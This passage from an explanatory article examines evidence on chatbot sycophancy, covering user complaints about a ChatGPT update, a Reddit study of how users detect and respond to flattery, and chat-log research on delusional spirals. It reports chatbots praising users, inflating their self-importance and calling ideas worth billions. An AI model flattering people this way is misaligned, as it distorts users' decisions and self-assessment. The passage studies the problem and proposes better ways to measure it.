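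The complaints are also weak evidence of whether users recognised an influence on themselves. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and neither account gives the number who complained. Neither mentions anyone reconsidering a decision they had made that weekend with the chatbot's encouragement.

### How Reddit users spot flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on a larger body of complaints from the second half of 2025. Its researchers collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by some 54,000 people, from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users tested the chatbot with bad arguments and compared it with its competitors. They also watched for stock phrases of praise, asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed, and compared newer versions of ChatGPT with older ones.

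Some users pretended to be a different person. Like the separate conversations Ghosh and colleagues suggest, this can show whether the chatbot sides with whoever is asking. For example, the woman could describe the cancelled weekend as if she were the friend.

Many users who noticed flattery told ChatGPT to challenge them or phrased their questions neutrally, while others moved to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One user had learned to skip the compliments and read only the rest of the reply, but would still read any one-sided arguments that followed.

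Some people who noticed the flattery wanted it to continue. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.5% expressed serious concerns. Some of the people who welcomed it said that validation had helped them get through a crisis or recognise that someone was abusing them.

Only about 0.26% of the posts raised the concern that flattery inflates people's opinion of themselves. This doesn't show that the problem is rare, because the researchers counted themes by searching for particular words, and the 73 terms they used to collect posts included "conversation", "letter" and "press", which would also bring in discussions unrelated to flattery.

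The posts the study cites reveal more than its percentages. The post illustrating inflated self-importance is about other people whom ChatGPT had supposedly convinced they were geniuses. Posts about emotional dependence and drifting away from friends also describe other people. This fits the third-person effect, but a few examples chosen by researchers cannot establish a pattern.

One user did report that ChatGPT had convinced them their project would succeed. They lost that confidence when other people began to say that its flattery was deliberate. They then gave up the project and said they could no longer tell what was real. What they had heard gave them a reason to doubt the chatbot but no better way to judge the project.

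### Why complaints and chat logs cannot give a rate

The number of complaints doesn't show how many people noticed an influence, because only some of those who notice will complain. Suppose a chatbot flatters 1,000 people. A forum will receive 25 complaints if 500 of them notice and one in twenty of those posts about it, or if 50 notice and half of those post. Counts of regret have the same problem, because researchers can count only the people who express it where someone is recording.

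Records of the most extreme cases probably also overrepresent users who came to doubt what the chatbot told them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user, for example by treating an idea as worth billions. Such logs show how intense flattery can become, but people who still believe the chatbot presumably have less reason to give their conversations to researchers studying delusions.

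Chat logs avoid some of this bias because they include people who never complained, but they don't record what users would otherwise have thought. A transcript might show the woman asking whether she was wrong, the chatbot reassuring her and her thanking it. It would look the same if she had already decided not to apologise. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance. Interviews would help establish what people did next, but they would rely on people's own accounts of what had influenced them.

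Companies could get better evidence from the trials they already run. OpenAI tested its update on a small number of users before release and could compare them with people using the existing version, but it measured which version people liked. It could also have asked both groups, a few days after they discussed a personal decision with the chatbot, how sure they were about the decision and whether the chatbot had affected their view.
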